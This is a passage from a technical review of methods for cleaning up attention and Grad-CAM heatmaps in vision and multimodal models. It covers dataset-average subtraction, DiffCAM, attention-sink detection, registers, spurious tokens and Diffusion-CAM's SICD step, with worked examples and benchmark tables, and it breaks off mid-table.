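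Both groups designed their corrections for pruning, and their results don't show that the corrections would improve a heatmap for "fork". Pruning only requires that the right patches be among those kept, so the exact scores matter little. FastV also ranks the patches before the model has written any of its answer, so its scores can't be specific to a particular answer word.

Tasks in which a model must pick the right image from several give more direct evidence that an average can reveal what the model attended to. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) reports that choosing the image with the most attention gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. Correcting for an attention pattern learned from a calibration set raised this to 64.4%, and a further correction to the model's answer scores raised it to 71.1%. The positions in this task are whole images, and an experimenter can put the right image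 in each position equally often, so the assumption of evenly spread evidence is much easier to satisfy than within a photograph.

### Subtracting an average to interpret a model

Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, subtract a dataset average for interpretation rather than pruning. They wanted to know how much attention a model pays to an object that doesn't belong in its surroundings, such as a large piece of ham on an office desk. They noticed that LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B attended to the same set of tokens in many images. So they averaged the image encoder's attention over the dataset, separately for each layer, and kept only what exceeded the average:

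A_clean = ReLU( A − A_avg )

They then combined these encoder maps with the language model's attention to the visual tokens, and compared the total on the object with the total on its surroundings. The model paid more attention to objects that fitted the scene poorly, mostly in layers 7 to 15. It also paid more attention to objects that it named correctly. They don't report the same comparison without the subtraction, so it is unclear how much the subtraction influenced these findings.

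The subtraction discards information that division would keep. Each row of attention sums to one, both in the image and in the average, so the total amount above the average equals the total amount below it. ReLU then sets everything below the average to zero. An image whose attention closely matches the average gets an almost empty map, even if the model attended to the right object.

The reference set is also less varied than its size suggests. The COOCo dataset has 18,395 images, but the researchers made them from 1,862 photographs by removing or replacing one object. Versions of the same photograph share most of their content, so for the standard error n is closer to 1,862, which is still plenty. The bigger concern is where objects usually appear, but the underlying collection controls for the location of its target objects, which should help.

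### Comparing an image with a chosen group

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses other images to decide which features matter rather than which positions are suspect. An image network computes many feature channels, each with a value at every location. DiffCAM averages each channel over all locations, which turns an image into a list of numbers, z. It does the same for every image in a reference group, then averages those lists to get μ.

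The method then looks for channel weights w that put the image far from the group's average, relative to how much the group itself varies:

J(w) = ( w·z − w·μ )² / Σ ( w·z(i) − w·μ )²

The sum runs over the reference images z(i). The best weights are

w = S⁻¹ (z − μ), where S = Σ ( z(i) − μ )( z(i) − μ )ᵀ

and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, as in other CAM methods.

For example, suppose an image exceeds the group's average by 2 in one channel and by 1 in another. The group varies widely in the first channel, where the sum of squares is 8, and very little in the second, where it is 0.5. If the channels are uncorrelated, their weights are 2/8 = 0.25 and 1/0.5 = 2. The second weight is eight times as large because the difference in that channel, though smaller, is far more unusual for the group.

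This calculation also fails with a single reference image, because the group's average is the image itself, so S is zero and has no inverse. With n reference images, S describes variation in at most n − 1 independent directions, and a network may have many more channels than that. Li, Zhao and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of S to keep the inverse stable. In any direction that the reference images don't cover, the weights depend on this constant rather than on observed variation.

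The comparison group determines what the heatmap explains. They compare a handwritten 9 with all other digits to explain why it is a 9, and with zeros to explain why it is not a 0. In the second case, the map highlights the bottom of the 9. When they compare misread zeros with ordinary ones, the maps highlight broken loops and stray strokes.

They tested how well the maps match human markings on everyday photographs (ImageNet) and on two sets of chest X-rays. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

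| Images | Model | DiffCAM | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.741 | 0.727 | 0.738 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 0.794 | 0.726 | 0.792 |
| X-rays, pneumonia | Inception-v3 | 0.492 | 0.467 | 0.366 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | Inception-v3 | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.071 |

On photographs, DiffCAM does about as well as LayerCAM, which needs no reference group. It does better on X-rays, though all the scores for collapsed lungs are very low. X-rays may suit DiffCAM better because chest X-rays all show the same anatomy from a similar angle, so disease is one of the main ways a patient's image differs from a healthy person's. Two everyday photographs can differ in many ways unrelated to the label.

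These tests used image classifiers, and Li, Zhao and colleagues also show examples from self-supervised image encoders. With a multimodal model, DiffCAM would give every word of a caption the same map, because it doesn't use the model's output. To avoid this, someone would have to choose a new reference group for each word, such as photographs of tables without forks for the word "fork". A tilt that affects all channels equally would also remain in the map, because each channel has one weight for the whole grid.

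### When the reference set misleads

People usually put their subject near the middle of a photograph, so the average heatmap contains real evidence there. Suppose a model has no position bias, and its heatmaps have a brightness of 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. If the object covers a central patch in 60% of the reference images and an edge patch in 10%, the average is 0.6 at the central patch and 0.1 at the edge patch. Subtracting this average from a heatmap leaves a brightness of 0.4 on an object in the centre and 0.9 on an object at the edge. Dividing the heatmap by the average gives about 1.7 and 10. Both corrections add a bias towards the edges that the model didn't have.

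The plot of long-vector tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* also mixes the effects of position and content. After the stripes had gone, these tokens still appeared more often near the borders than in the centre. The researchers interpret this to mean that the encoder reuses patches with little information, which tend to lie near the borders because photographs are centred on objects. If so, the frequency map reflects how photographers frame their subjects as well as how the model behaves, and it would be misleading for a photograph with its subject at the edge.

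A blank reference image might avoid this problem because it contains no evidence, but it could also trigger a bias that ordinary photographs don't. When Zhao and colleagues filled the padding with a constant colour, the image's mean colour or random noise, the padded area drew abnormally high attention in every case. When they used mirrored image content instead, the high attention moved to the real background. Shifting photographs by random amounts would be safer than using blank images, because it separates an object's identity from its position.

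Common objects cause a similar problem. In a reference set of street scenes, the road is nearly always at the bottom, so the correction would weaken the map for "road" at the bottom, where the evidence is. A recurring pattern can also be something the model relies on, like the water behind the misnamed land birds. *Global Saliency* (2019) describes adding up heatmaps over a dataset to measure how much a classifier relied on ink marks that accompanied some classes more than others. Subtracting the average would weaken that pattern.

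Position averages also require every image to use the same grid, but many newer models adapt the grid to the image. A 24 × 24 grid and a grid with 12 rows of 48 both have 576 tokens, but token 300 is halfway across the first and a quarter of the way across the second. Merlo and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images of 640 × 640 pixels, which made up 86% of their dataset. Zhang and colleagues resize the average to fit each new grid.

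A resized average works better with division than with subtraction. If an image has four times as many visual tokens as the images used for the average, each token gets roughly a quarter of the attention, but the resized average keeps its old values. Dividing by that average makes every score about four times too small, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Subtracting it without rescaling it first would make most of the map negative.

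A correction can also be too strong or too weak for images unlike those used to calibrate it. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements for FastV, k ranged from 0.70 on science questions to 0.96 on POPE. After their correction, the k fitted to the selection counts on science questions was −0.47, so the tilt had reversed and the pruner kept the last tokens about 0.6 times as often as the first. A pruner can still score well despite such a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues calibrated on photographs, but with a quarter of the tokens left, their complete pruner scored 81.1 on scanned documents with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 71.3 for FastV.

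Averaging heatmaps position by position across many images cannot remove a confounder that is specific to one image. The plate that lights up in the map for "fork" is in a different place in every photograph, so it barely affects the average. The same applies to attention sinks that move between images. If a sink with a brightness of 1 appeared at a random one of 576 positions in each image, it would add less than 0.002 to the average at any position.

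Such a confounder may still be detectable if it has a measurable property other than its position. *Bifocal* (2026), another pruning paper, reports that patches with unusually long vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder take 17% to 22% of the attention from the encoder's summary token, and that each gets 14 to 19 times as much as an ordinary patch. The method fits a straight line relating attention to vector length within each image and keeps the remainder. This needs only one image, but it also assumes that vector length carries no evidence. Comparing the vectors themselves across images, instead of their positions, can also help, since *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the average vector of the encoder's sinks was nearly identical across 1,000 images.

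## Tokens that look alike in every image

Averaging by position misses attention sinks that move from image to image, but it may still be possible to detect them from their internal vectors. A token that carries little information about its own patch can have nearly the same vector in every image. Researchers usually compare these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, regardless of their lengths.

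### Grouping tokens by their vectors

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* applies this comparison to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 10,000 COCO photographs and the visual tokens as they enter the language model. Within each image, the researchers group tokens whose similarity to a chosen token is at least 0.9. They average each group's vectors, scale the result to length one, and look for its best match among the groups of another image:

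s(i) = max over j of ( c(i) · c′(j) )

Here c(i) is the average vector of group i in one image, and c′(j) is the average vector of group j in the other. If s(i) stays close to 1 over many pairs of images, the group looks the same whatever the photographs show. The formula doesn't use position, so the tokens can be anywhere in the image.

About 60% of the tokens carry information specific to the image, and the paper calls these "alive". About 30% are "dead" tokens, which are nearly identical across images and get little attention. Most of the rest are sinks. The sinks that draw attention inside the language model already have a cross-image similarity above 0.95 when they enter it, before they start to behave as sinks at around the second layer.

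The researchers then removed each kind of token from the input and tested the model on twelve benchmarks:

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding false reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many alive tokens as there are dead ones | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

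Removing the dead tokens raises the average score by one point. Nearly all of that gain comes from three tests where the model has to locate an object from a description, and the other nine scores hardly change. So the dead tokens are useless for most tasks, and they seem to interfere with locating objects.

Dead tokens should matter little in attention heatmaps, since they never get more than 8% of the attention. In a projection map, however, they would all get nearly the same score, because their vectors stay similar through all the layers of the language model. If that score were positive for "fork", up to a third of the map could be highlighted in a photograph with no fork. This follows from the projection formula, but the paper doesn't test it on heatmaps.

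Repetitive token groups may be a problem of older models. LLaVA-1.5-13B has almost the same groups as the 7B version, but the researchers found none in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. They attribute the difference to newer image encoders, whose tokens are more varied.

### A sink test that runs on one image

Comparing vectors across images requires other images. Kang and colleagues avoid this by using a known property of sinks in language models, which is that a few fixed dimensions of their vectors take on enormous values. For a token with vector x of length D, they compute

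φ(x) = max over d in the sink dimensions of |x(d)| / √( (1/D) Σ x(k)² )

The denominator is the root mean square of the vector, a measure of the typical size of its entries. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. For models built on LLaMA-2-7B, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sink dimensions are 1415 and 2533.

The vectors in that model have 4,096 dimensions. The table applies the test to three invented tokens, each with a value of 0.5 in every dimension not listed:

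| Token | Dimension 1415 | Dimension 2533 | Dimension 458 | Root mean square | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.815 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary token | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 4.0 |
| Large value in another dimension | 2 | 1 | 40 | 0.801 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the whole vector by ten leaves φ unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold. The highest possible value is √4096 = 64, which occurs when one sink dimension is nonzero and all the others are zero. At the threshold of 20, a single dimension accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length, 400 times its share if all dimensions were equal in magnitude.

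The test misses the token in the last row, whose value is as extreme as the sink's, because it checks only dimensions 1415 and 2533. The same error could occur if someone used one model's constants on another. Dimension 458 is one of the two sink dimensions of Qwen2-VL-7B, along with 2570. LLaVA-1.5-13B and VILA-13B share 2100 and 4743, and InternVL2-8B has only one, 3584.

Kang and colleagues took these numbers from earlier work on text models, which found the same dimensions across inputs and layers. Training a language model to accept images doesn't change these dimensions, so one calibration works for every multimodal model built on the same language model. They chose the threshold after plotting φ against attention for 100 questions about images, where the tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separated groups.

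The test therefore falls between the methods that use a reference set and those that use one input. Running it requires only the current image, and it works on a grid of any shape, but its constants are based on what researchers saw in many earlier inputs. A new base model needs new constants, which should be easy to find because the start-of-sequence token's vector has spikes in the same dimensions.

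The paper that describes dead tokens has a similar shortcut for finding the language model's visual sinks, which is to compare each visual token with the vectors of the entries in the model's vocabulary. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the entry nearest to the sinks is the word fragment "jav", so checking which visual tokens are nearest to "jav" is enough to find the sinks in a new image.

Neither test uses the word being explained, so they can remove brightness that appears for every word but not brightness on a plate when the word is "fork".

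### Blocking sinks and reusing their attention

Finding a sink doesn't establish that its brightness is misleading. The main evidence for that comes from an experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which blocking the visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B had little effect on its performance, but blocking the same number of random visual tokens hurt it. They used POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, and blocked each token by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero.

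They acknowledge two weaknesses in this comparison. Zero weights are unlike anything in the model's training, so some of the effect may come from the intervention itself. They also chose new random tokens at every layer, while sinks tend to persist across layers. The random condition therefore disrupted many more patches over the whole network, which may exaggerate the contrast.

A separate measurement by Kang and colleagues avoids these problems. They multiplied each attention weight by the vector it carries into the text token and took the length of the result. By this measure, visual sinks contribute less than other visual tokens despite their large weights. This is good evidence that raw attention doesn't measure influence, at least for these tokens.

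Visual sinks lie in the background only slightly more often than visual tokens in general, so their location is weaker evidence than it first appears. On the Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5% of visual sinks lie in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens. On COCO the figures are 93.7% and 90.5%. The remaining 6% to 10% of sinks lie on a labelled object, and deleting them leaves holes in the heatmap where the object is.

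Kang and colleagues then put the sinks' attention to use. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution, takes a fraction p of the attention that goes to sinks, including sinks in the text, and gives it to the other visual tokens:

Ω = p · Σ over sinks of α(i, j)

new α(i, j) = α(i, j) · ( 1 + Ω / Σ over non-sink visual tokens of α(i, k) )

The paper sets p to 0.6. Suppose that in one head the sinks get 0.5 of the attention and the other visual tokens get 0.3 in total. Then Ω is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the sinks keep 0.2 and the weight of every other visual token doubles.

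All the non-sink visual tokens grow by the same factor, so their relative brightness doesn't change. For a single head's heatmap, this has the same effect as turning down the sinks. Any position bias among the other patches remains.

The redistribution applies only to heads that give at least 0.2 of their attention to the image and direct most of it to non-sink tokens. When Kang and colleagues applied it to every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks. When they applied it only to the selected heads, the gains were consistent but mostly small. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 84.8% to 85.9% on POPE and from 31.1 to 33.7 on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended answers, while Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 64.5 to 64.7 on the question-answering benchmark GQA. Kang and colleagues suggest that masking sinks would also make heatmaps more reliable and show examples, but they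 don't score the maps against object outlines.

### Registers for the image encoder

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes a similar artefact in image encoders, tokens with long vectors. Its remedy was to train the encoder with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The long vectors then formed in the registers, and the attention maps became smoother, but the encoder has to be retrained from scratch.

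Later work adds registers to encoders that are already trained. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) adds them to a copy of the encoder, which then learns from the frozen original without labelled images. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) add registers without any training.

They first looked for the source of the long vectors. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a common encoder, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently highly active at the affected patches across images. To find such neurons automatically, they mark every token whose vector is longer than 75 in a set of images, then average each neuron's activity over the marked tokens. The ten neurons with the highest averages are the "register neurons".

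For a new image, they append one blank token to the input. They copy each register neuron's highest activation into that token and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else, so the long vector forms in the added token instead of in the image. As with the sink dimensions, finding the neurons requires many images, after which the method can be applied to a single image.

The edit left OpenCLIP's ImageNet classification accuracy at 71.3%. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the register neurons without moving their activity elsewhere, accuracy fell by about 20%. The encoder evidently needs these activations somewhere, though not on any particular patch, which is a good reason to move them rather than delete them. But the cleaner heatmap then comes from an edited model, so using it to explain the original assumes that the edit changed nothing relevant.

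Researchers disagree about what the long-vector tokens contain. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2. A classifier given only a long-vector token predicted the right ImageNet category 84.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a token from the middle of the image. *To Sink or Not to Sink* likewise finds that the encoder's sinks hold coarse information about the whole scene and significantly affect a multimodal model's output. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* concludes instead that these tokens are mostly redundant, because their average vectors have a similarity above 0.99 across images and removing them does not reduce performance.

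These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length, since √(2 − 2 · 0.99) ≈ 0.14. A classifier can learn to use that difference even though it barely lowers the similarity score. If removing a token has no effect, the same information may be available from other tokens. The classifier test also used a different encoder (DINOv2) than LLaVA-1.5 does (CLIP).

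The token for a patch of blank wall can carry information about the whole scene. If a heatmap highlights that patch, the model may depend on the token but not on anything visible there.

### Tokens that describe the wrong place

*UniRefiner* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a token as spurious if it fails to represent what is at its own location, and distinguishes three types of such tokens in image encoders.

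Fixed-pattern tokens look the same in unrelated images. To find them, Qiu and colleagues compare each token with all the tokens of one randomly chosen reference image and flag it if its similarity to the closest match exceeds a threshold.

Global-proxy tokens represent the whole scene, so their vectors differ from image to image, and a search for vectors that recur across images will miss them. Counting how often they occur at each position across images would catch them only if they kept appearing in the same places. Qiu and colleagues expose them by joining two images. Suppose the encoder processes a photograph of a dog and one of a street, placed side by side, as a single picture. A global-proxy token in the dog half now represents the combined scene, so it closely matches tokens of the same type in the street half. When the encoder processes the street alone, the match disappears because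 the scene has changed.

Attention-hijacked tokens have lost their own content to more distinctive neighbours. An example is a patch of road that comes to look like the bus next to it. Its vector resembles that of a real bus patch, so similarity can't reveal the problem. Qiu and colleagues use the attention that each token receives from the others, averaged over layers:

h(j) = (1/L) Σ over layers Σ over i of A(i, j)

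A low h(j) means that other tokens rarely draw on token j, which they take as a sign that its content has been overwritten.

Of the three, only hijacking could help explain why the map for "fork" spreads onto the plate. Removing sinks wouldn't prevent this spread.

All three tests can flag good tokens. If the dog photograph and the reference image both contain blue sky, two accurate sky tokens may match closely enough to count as fixed patterns. Comparing each token with several reference images and counting the matches would make this less likely. The hijacking test can flag a plain patch whose content is intact, because other tokens may make little use of it. The cut-off for h depends on the mean and spread within each image, so it can flag the least-used patches even where nothing has gone wrong.

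These uncertainties also affect the estimate of how common spurious tokens are. Across 1,000 images, Qiu and colleagues classified more than 40% of the tokens in EVA-CLIP-8B, a large encoder, as spurious. The figure depends on the thresholds, but it suggests that looking only for unusually long vectors would miss many spurious tokens.

Qiu and colleagues address this by fine-tuning the encoder on 5,000 images. They surround each image with patches of random noise that serve as registers, then train the image tokens to match the original encoder's good tokens and the registers to match its spurious ones. After this training, the encoder needs no reference image. On ADE20K, a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a scene, EVA-CLIP-8B's overlap with human labels rose from 42.5% to 51.9%. When they left out the hijacking test, the region marked as bus in their example spread over the road again.

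Such a large gain in labelling pixels suggests that many tokens now represent their own locations better. But the main experiments cover segmentation, depth estimation and image generation, and don't test a multimodal model's answers. A heatmap from the refined encoder also wouldn't explain a deployed model that still uses the original one.

### Do the sinks matter after all?

The evidence for discarding sinks comes largely from tests with short answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenPenalty* that the tokens with massive activations are crucial for understanding context, and that interfering with them harms longer outputs such as captions.

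They draw on earlier experiments with text models, in which disturbing the largest query and key values badly damaged tasks that depend on the current context. They also tested Kang and colleagues' redistribution on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It improved short answers, but they report that it worsened performance on CHAIR, which checks captions for objects that aren't in the image.

The CHAIR results are less clear than that. The table shows the two error rates, for which lower is better:

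| Source of the comparison | Captions with a false object (%), before → after | False objects among all objects named (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, comparison of methods | 51.0 → 52.4 | 15.2 → 14.5 |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, comparison of models | 48.0 → 52.4 | 13.9 → 14.5 |
| Kang and colleagues | 45.0 → 43.2 | 14.7 → 13.8 |

The paper's two comparisons have different starting points for the same model. In one, the share of false objects falls, and recall of the objects present rises from 75.2% to 79.1%. A caption that names more objects has more chances to include a false one, so the higher share of captions with an error does not necessarily mean that the model understood the image less well.

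Redistribution is also a poor test of whether visual sinks carry context. It takes attention from text sinks too and amplifies every other visual token in the selected heads, and either change could affect a caption. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also define massive activation by the size of the product of query and key, whereas Kang and colleagues look for spikes in fixed dimensions of the token's vector, so the two definitions may select different tokens. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues present as a theorem the claim that removing such tokens must reduce performance, but their support for it is experimental.

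Still, the objection identifies a gap in the evidence, because the twelve benchmarks on which LLaVA-1.5-7B did just as well without its sinks include no long captions, and neither does POPE. People often use heatmaps on captions, and a token that is dispensable for a yes-or-no answer could matter more fifty words into a description. A more direct test would repeat the removal experiment on long captions and remove only visual sinks.

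## Diffusion-CAM: finding confounders from repeated words and outliers

Zuo and colleagues designed Diffusion-CAM for diffusion multimodal models, whose answers lack the left-to-right order that Estimated Causal Inference (ECI) uses. Diffusion-CAM's debiasing step, Single-Instance Causal Debiasing (SICD), looks for confounders in words that the answer repeats and in patches that are far brighter than the rest of the map.

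### From parallel decoding to a raw heatmap

A diffusion model's answer starts as a row of masks, which are placeholders without words. At each step, according to *Context Tokens are Anchors* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts a word and its probability for every masked position. It fills in the few positions with the highest probabilities and leaves the others for later steps. Attention runs in both directions, so a word near the end of the answer can influence one near the start.

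Zuo and colleagues compute a heatmap by adding up the scores of all the answer tokens and applying Grad-CAM to the total at an intermediate layer. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the raw map M before ReLU is the sum of the maps that the answer tokens would have had separately. For "a plate with a fork", M mixes the maps for "plate" and "fork" with those for "a" and "with". M explains the answer as a whole, whereas Token Activation Map gives each word its own map.

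The calculation also needs a step at which the model still holds vectors for the whole image. LaViDa, one of the diffusion models that Zuo and colleagues examined, processes the image and prompt once, then stores and reuses the results. The sequence has 579 positions in that first pass, and the image ends at position 551. In later steps the sequence has only 64 positions, none of which belong to the image. Zuo and colleagues logged 6,600 passes for 200 images, and only the 200 first passes (3%) were usable. Models that keep the full sequence at every step would offer more steps to choose from.

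The first pass comes before the model has filled in any word, so the visual vectors in a LaViDa heatmap are the same whatever the answer is, and only the gradient depends on the answer. The heatmap also can't show whether the model used different parts of the image as it filled in the answer. This may not matter much, since Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note that image and prompt tokens change little from step to step, which makes it possible to store them.

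The choice of layer has a large effect on Diffusion-CAM's results. With all its clean-up steps, the method reaches an Obj-IoU of 30.1% at layer 10 and 29.6% at layer 20, but only 22.4% at layer 25 and 19.1% at layer 29. At layer 29, the map is on average only 1.03 times as bright on the objects as elsewhere.

### Four clean-up modules

Adaptive Kernel Denoising filters out isolated bright specks. Distribution-Aware Confidence Gating sorts each map into one of four types by its average brightness and variance, then refines it with a percentile cut-off that depends on the type. Contextual Background Attenuation dims the area around the target.

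SICD, the fourth module, is based on the hypothesis that if two captions mean the same thing, the one with more redundant function words gives a more diffuse heatmap. Zuo and colleagues call this the "linguistic economy" hypothesis. Words such as "the" and "a" tend to recur within a caption, so repetition could be a sign of redundancy.

SICD combines two maps into an estimate of the interference:

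I = ω_rep · M_rep + ω_out · M_out

M_rep holds activations tied to repeated words, and M_out holds statistical outliers. The two ω values are weights. A patch counts as an outlier if its brightness exceeds

μ + 2σ

where μ is the mean of the map and σ its standard deviation. Zuo and colleagues observed bright patches in the sky and in corners of their raw maps, and they link these to the long-vector tokens of image encoders. SICD doesn't examine the vectors, though. It goes by brightness in the heatmap, which an object can have too.

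The bound depends on each map's own values, so even a map with nothing wrong can have outliers. If brightness followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of patches would exceed the bound, or about 13 patches on a 24 × 24 grid. No map can have more than a fifth of its patches above the bound. SICD has a gate that lets it run only on maps with high variance or strong skew, which may be meant to prevent needless corrections. A skewed map has a long tail of values on one side, such as a few very bright patches among many dim ones.

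### How much to subtract

Like ECI, SICD uses least squares to decide how much of the interference to remove, but it adds an upper limit. The strength λ* is the value between 0 and λ_max that minimises

Σ ( M(p) − λ · I(p) )²

This sum is a parabola in λ, with its lowest point at ⟨M, I⟩ / ⟨I, I⟩. If that point lies beyond the cap, the sum is still falling when λ reaches λ_max, so the cap itself is the best permitted value. Neither map has negative values, so the lower limit never matters. The closed form is

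λ* = min( λ_max, ⟨M, I⟩ / ⟨I, I⟩ )

and the corrected map is

M_clean = M − λ* · I

As an example, take a map of 100 patches in which three background specks are much brighter than the object. The mean is 0.167 and the standard deviation is also about 0.167, so the outlier bound is 0.50 and only the specks exceed it. Suppose that the answer has no repeated words, that M_out keeps the specks at their own brightness, and that ω_out is 0.5:

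| | Object (20 patches) | Background (77 patches) | Specks (3 patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map M | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Interference I | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| λ* · I without a cap, λ* = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Corrected map without a cap | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Corrected map with λ_max = 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Without a cap, the specks vanish and leave holes slightly darker than their surroundings. Changing the weight makes no difference. If ω_out were 0.25, the map I would be half as bright, λ* would be twice as large, and their product would stay the same. For the same reason, when both terms are present and the cap doesn't take effect, only the ratio of the two weights matters. If the cap does take effect, their absolute size matters too, and the specks keep part of their brightness.

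Zuo and colleagues don't give values for the weights or the cap, so readers can't work out how strongly SICD corrects a given map or which of the two kinds of confounder it mainly removes.

Tests of another module, Distribution-Aware Confidence Gating, show how much such choices can matter. Zuo and colleagues varied its thresholds and percentiles on 200 COCO images and concluded that the results were stable. Obj-IoU was 21.5% with their chosen settings and 0.6 to 1.8 points lower with the fifteen alternatives. That range is narrow, but the whole module adds only 1.1 points in the main ablation.

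### Where does the map of repeated words come from?

The description of M_rep has a more basic gap. Zuo and colleagues write that all the clean-up modules "operate only on the final 2D activation map and simple map statistics", with no further passes through the model. This is enough to find outliers, but the final map has only one number per patch, and each number already combines the contributions of all the answer tokens. No calculation on that map alone can recover how much a repeated word such as "the" contributed.

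The information about words must enter somewhere else. One possibility is a separate gradient for the repeated words, but this would require another backward pass. SICD takes about 10 milliseconds on a CPU, while producing the raw map takes about 4.9 seconds on a GPU, so the extra pass would have to be part of the earlier stage.

Another possibility is to multiply the stored visual vectors by the classifier's weights for the repeated words, as ECI does for context tokens. This needs no extra pass, but it uses more than the final map. The computation would also grow with the length of the vectors, whereas the complexity Zuo and colleagues list for SICD depends only on the number of patches. The two options would generally give different versions of M_rep, because a gradient map and a classifier projection differ at an intermediate layer. The abstract in the ACL proceedings mentions "redundant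 token correlations" without explaining how to measure them, so anyone who reimplements SICD from this description has to guess.

It is also uncertain that repetition marks function words in a diffusion model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had LLaDA-V, another model of this kind, caption 500 COCO photographs. When they sped it up by reusing stored results between steps, the captions became severely repetitive. Their main measure was the share of answer positions that hold the same token as the position before:

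ARR = (number of tokens identical to the previous one) / (M − 1)

where M is the length of the answer. It counts a stuttered "dog" as readily as a stuttered "the". They found that attention became scattered when this happened, and that predictions around the repeated words remained uncertain even in deep layers. Repetition of this sort is a decoding fault, and it would tell SICD nothing about whether a word is redundant. LaViDa may be less prone to it. Its later steps still process all 64 answer positions, whereas the method used with LLaDA-V also reuses results for parts of the answer.

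### Measuring the gain

Zuo and colleagues use a more lenient version of Obj-IoU. Li and colleagues compare each object word's map with the mask of that object, whereas Zuo and colleagues take the best overlap with any object class. A map that covers the plate but misses the fork can therefore still score well, because only its overlap with the plate counts. Zuo and colleagues also drop Func-IoU, the score for function words, although function words are the reason for SICD's repetition term.

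Two new measures replace it. Contrast is the average brightness inside the object's mask divided by the average brightness outside it. Concentration is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the mask. In the 100-patch example, removing the specks raises contrast from 2.2 to 3.1 and concentration from 36% to 44%.

Concentration depends heavily on the size of the object. A uniform map has a contrast of 1 and a concentration equal to the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The published averages imply that this fraction is roughly a quarter on COCO Caption and two thirds on GranDf, so high concentration is less impressive on GranDf than on COCO Caption.

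The overall score, F3, is the harmonic mean of the three measures, with contrast divided by 20 and limited to 1:

F3 = 3 / ( 1 / Obj-IoU + 1 / min(contrast / 20, 1) + 1 / concentration )

An object would have to be 20 times as bright as its surroundings to get the maximum contrast score. The measured ratios are between about 1.4 and 2.6, so contrast is nearly always the smallest of the three terms and lowers F3. With the best contrast in the comparison, 2.58, F3 could not exceed 31% even if the other two measures were perfect.

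Zuo and colleagues tested each module by adding it alone to the raw map on COCO Caption:

| Clean-up | Obj-IoU (%) | Contrast | Concentration (%) | F3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.12 | 2.19 | 41.42 | 18.16 |
| Adaptive Kernel Denoising | 25.85 | 2.28 | 44.01 | 20.16 |
| Distribution-Aware Confidence Gating | 21.22 | 2.20 | 47.94 | 18.88 |
| Contextual Background Attenuation | 21.42 | 2.41 | 42.63 | 19.59 |
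| SICD | 24.11 | 2.29 | 44.31 | 19.82 |
| All four | 30.10 | 2.58 | 51.44 | 23.04 |

SICD raises Obj-IoU by 4 points, the second-largest gain after the filter's 5.7. These averages include any maps that the gate left unchanged, so the effect on the maps SICD changed may be larger.

The table doesn't separate the effects of SICD's two terms, and the outlier term could produce such a gain without using any information about words. In the 100-patch example, the Otsu threshold falls between the specks and everything else, so only the specks count as bright and the overlap with the object is zero. When the specks are removed, the threshold falls between the object and the background, and the overlap rises to 100%. With a cap of 1, which leaves the specks at 0.5, the overlap is still 87%. The object's brightness is 0.3 in all three cases.

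If most of SICD's effect comes from the outlier term, SICD largely duplicates the filter, which also targets isolated bright patches. The four modules' individual gains in Obj-IoU add up to 12.1 points, but using all four together raises it by 10, which is consistent with some duplication. How much SICD adds to the full pipeline is unknown, because the ablation doesn't test the other three modules without it.

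### Comparison with earlier methods

The baselines are Grad-CAM, Token Activation Map and LLaVA-CAM, which Li and colleagues describe as a smoothed version of Grad-CAM++ applied to LLaVA.

| Method | COCO Obj-IoU (%) | COCO contrast | COCO F3 (%) | GranDf Obj-IoU (%) | GranDf contrast | GranDf F3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.93 | 2.04 | 17.43 | 17.82 | 1.48 | 14.67 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 20.02 | 2.18 | 18.08 | 18.16 | 1.41 | 14.22 |
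| Token Activation Map | 15.21 | 2.51 | 17.61 | 20.39 | 1.36 | 14.23 |
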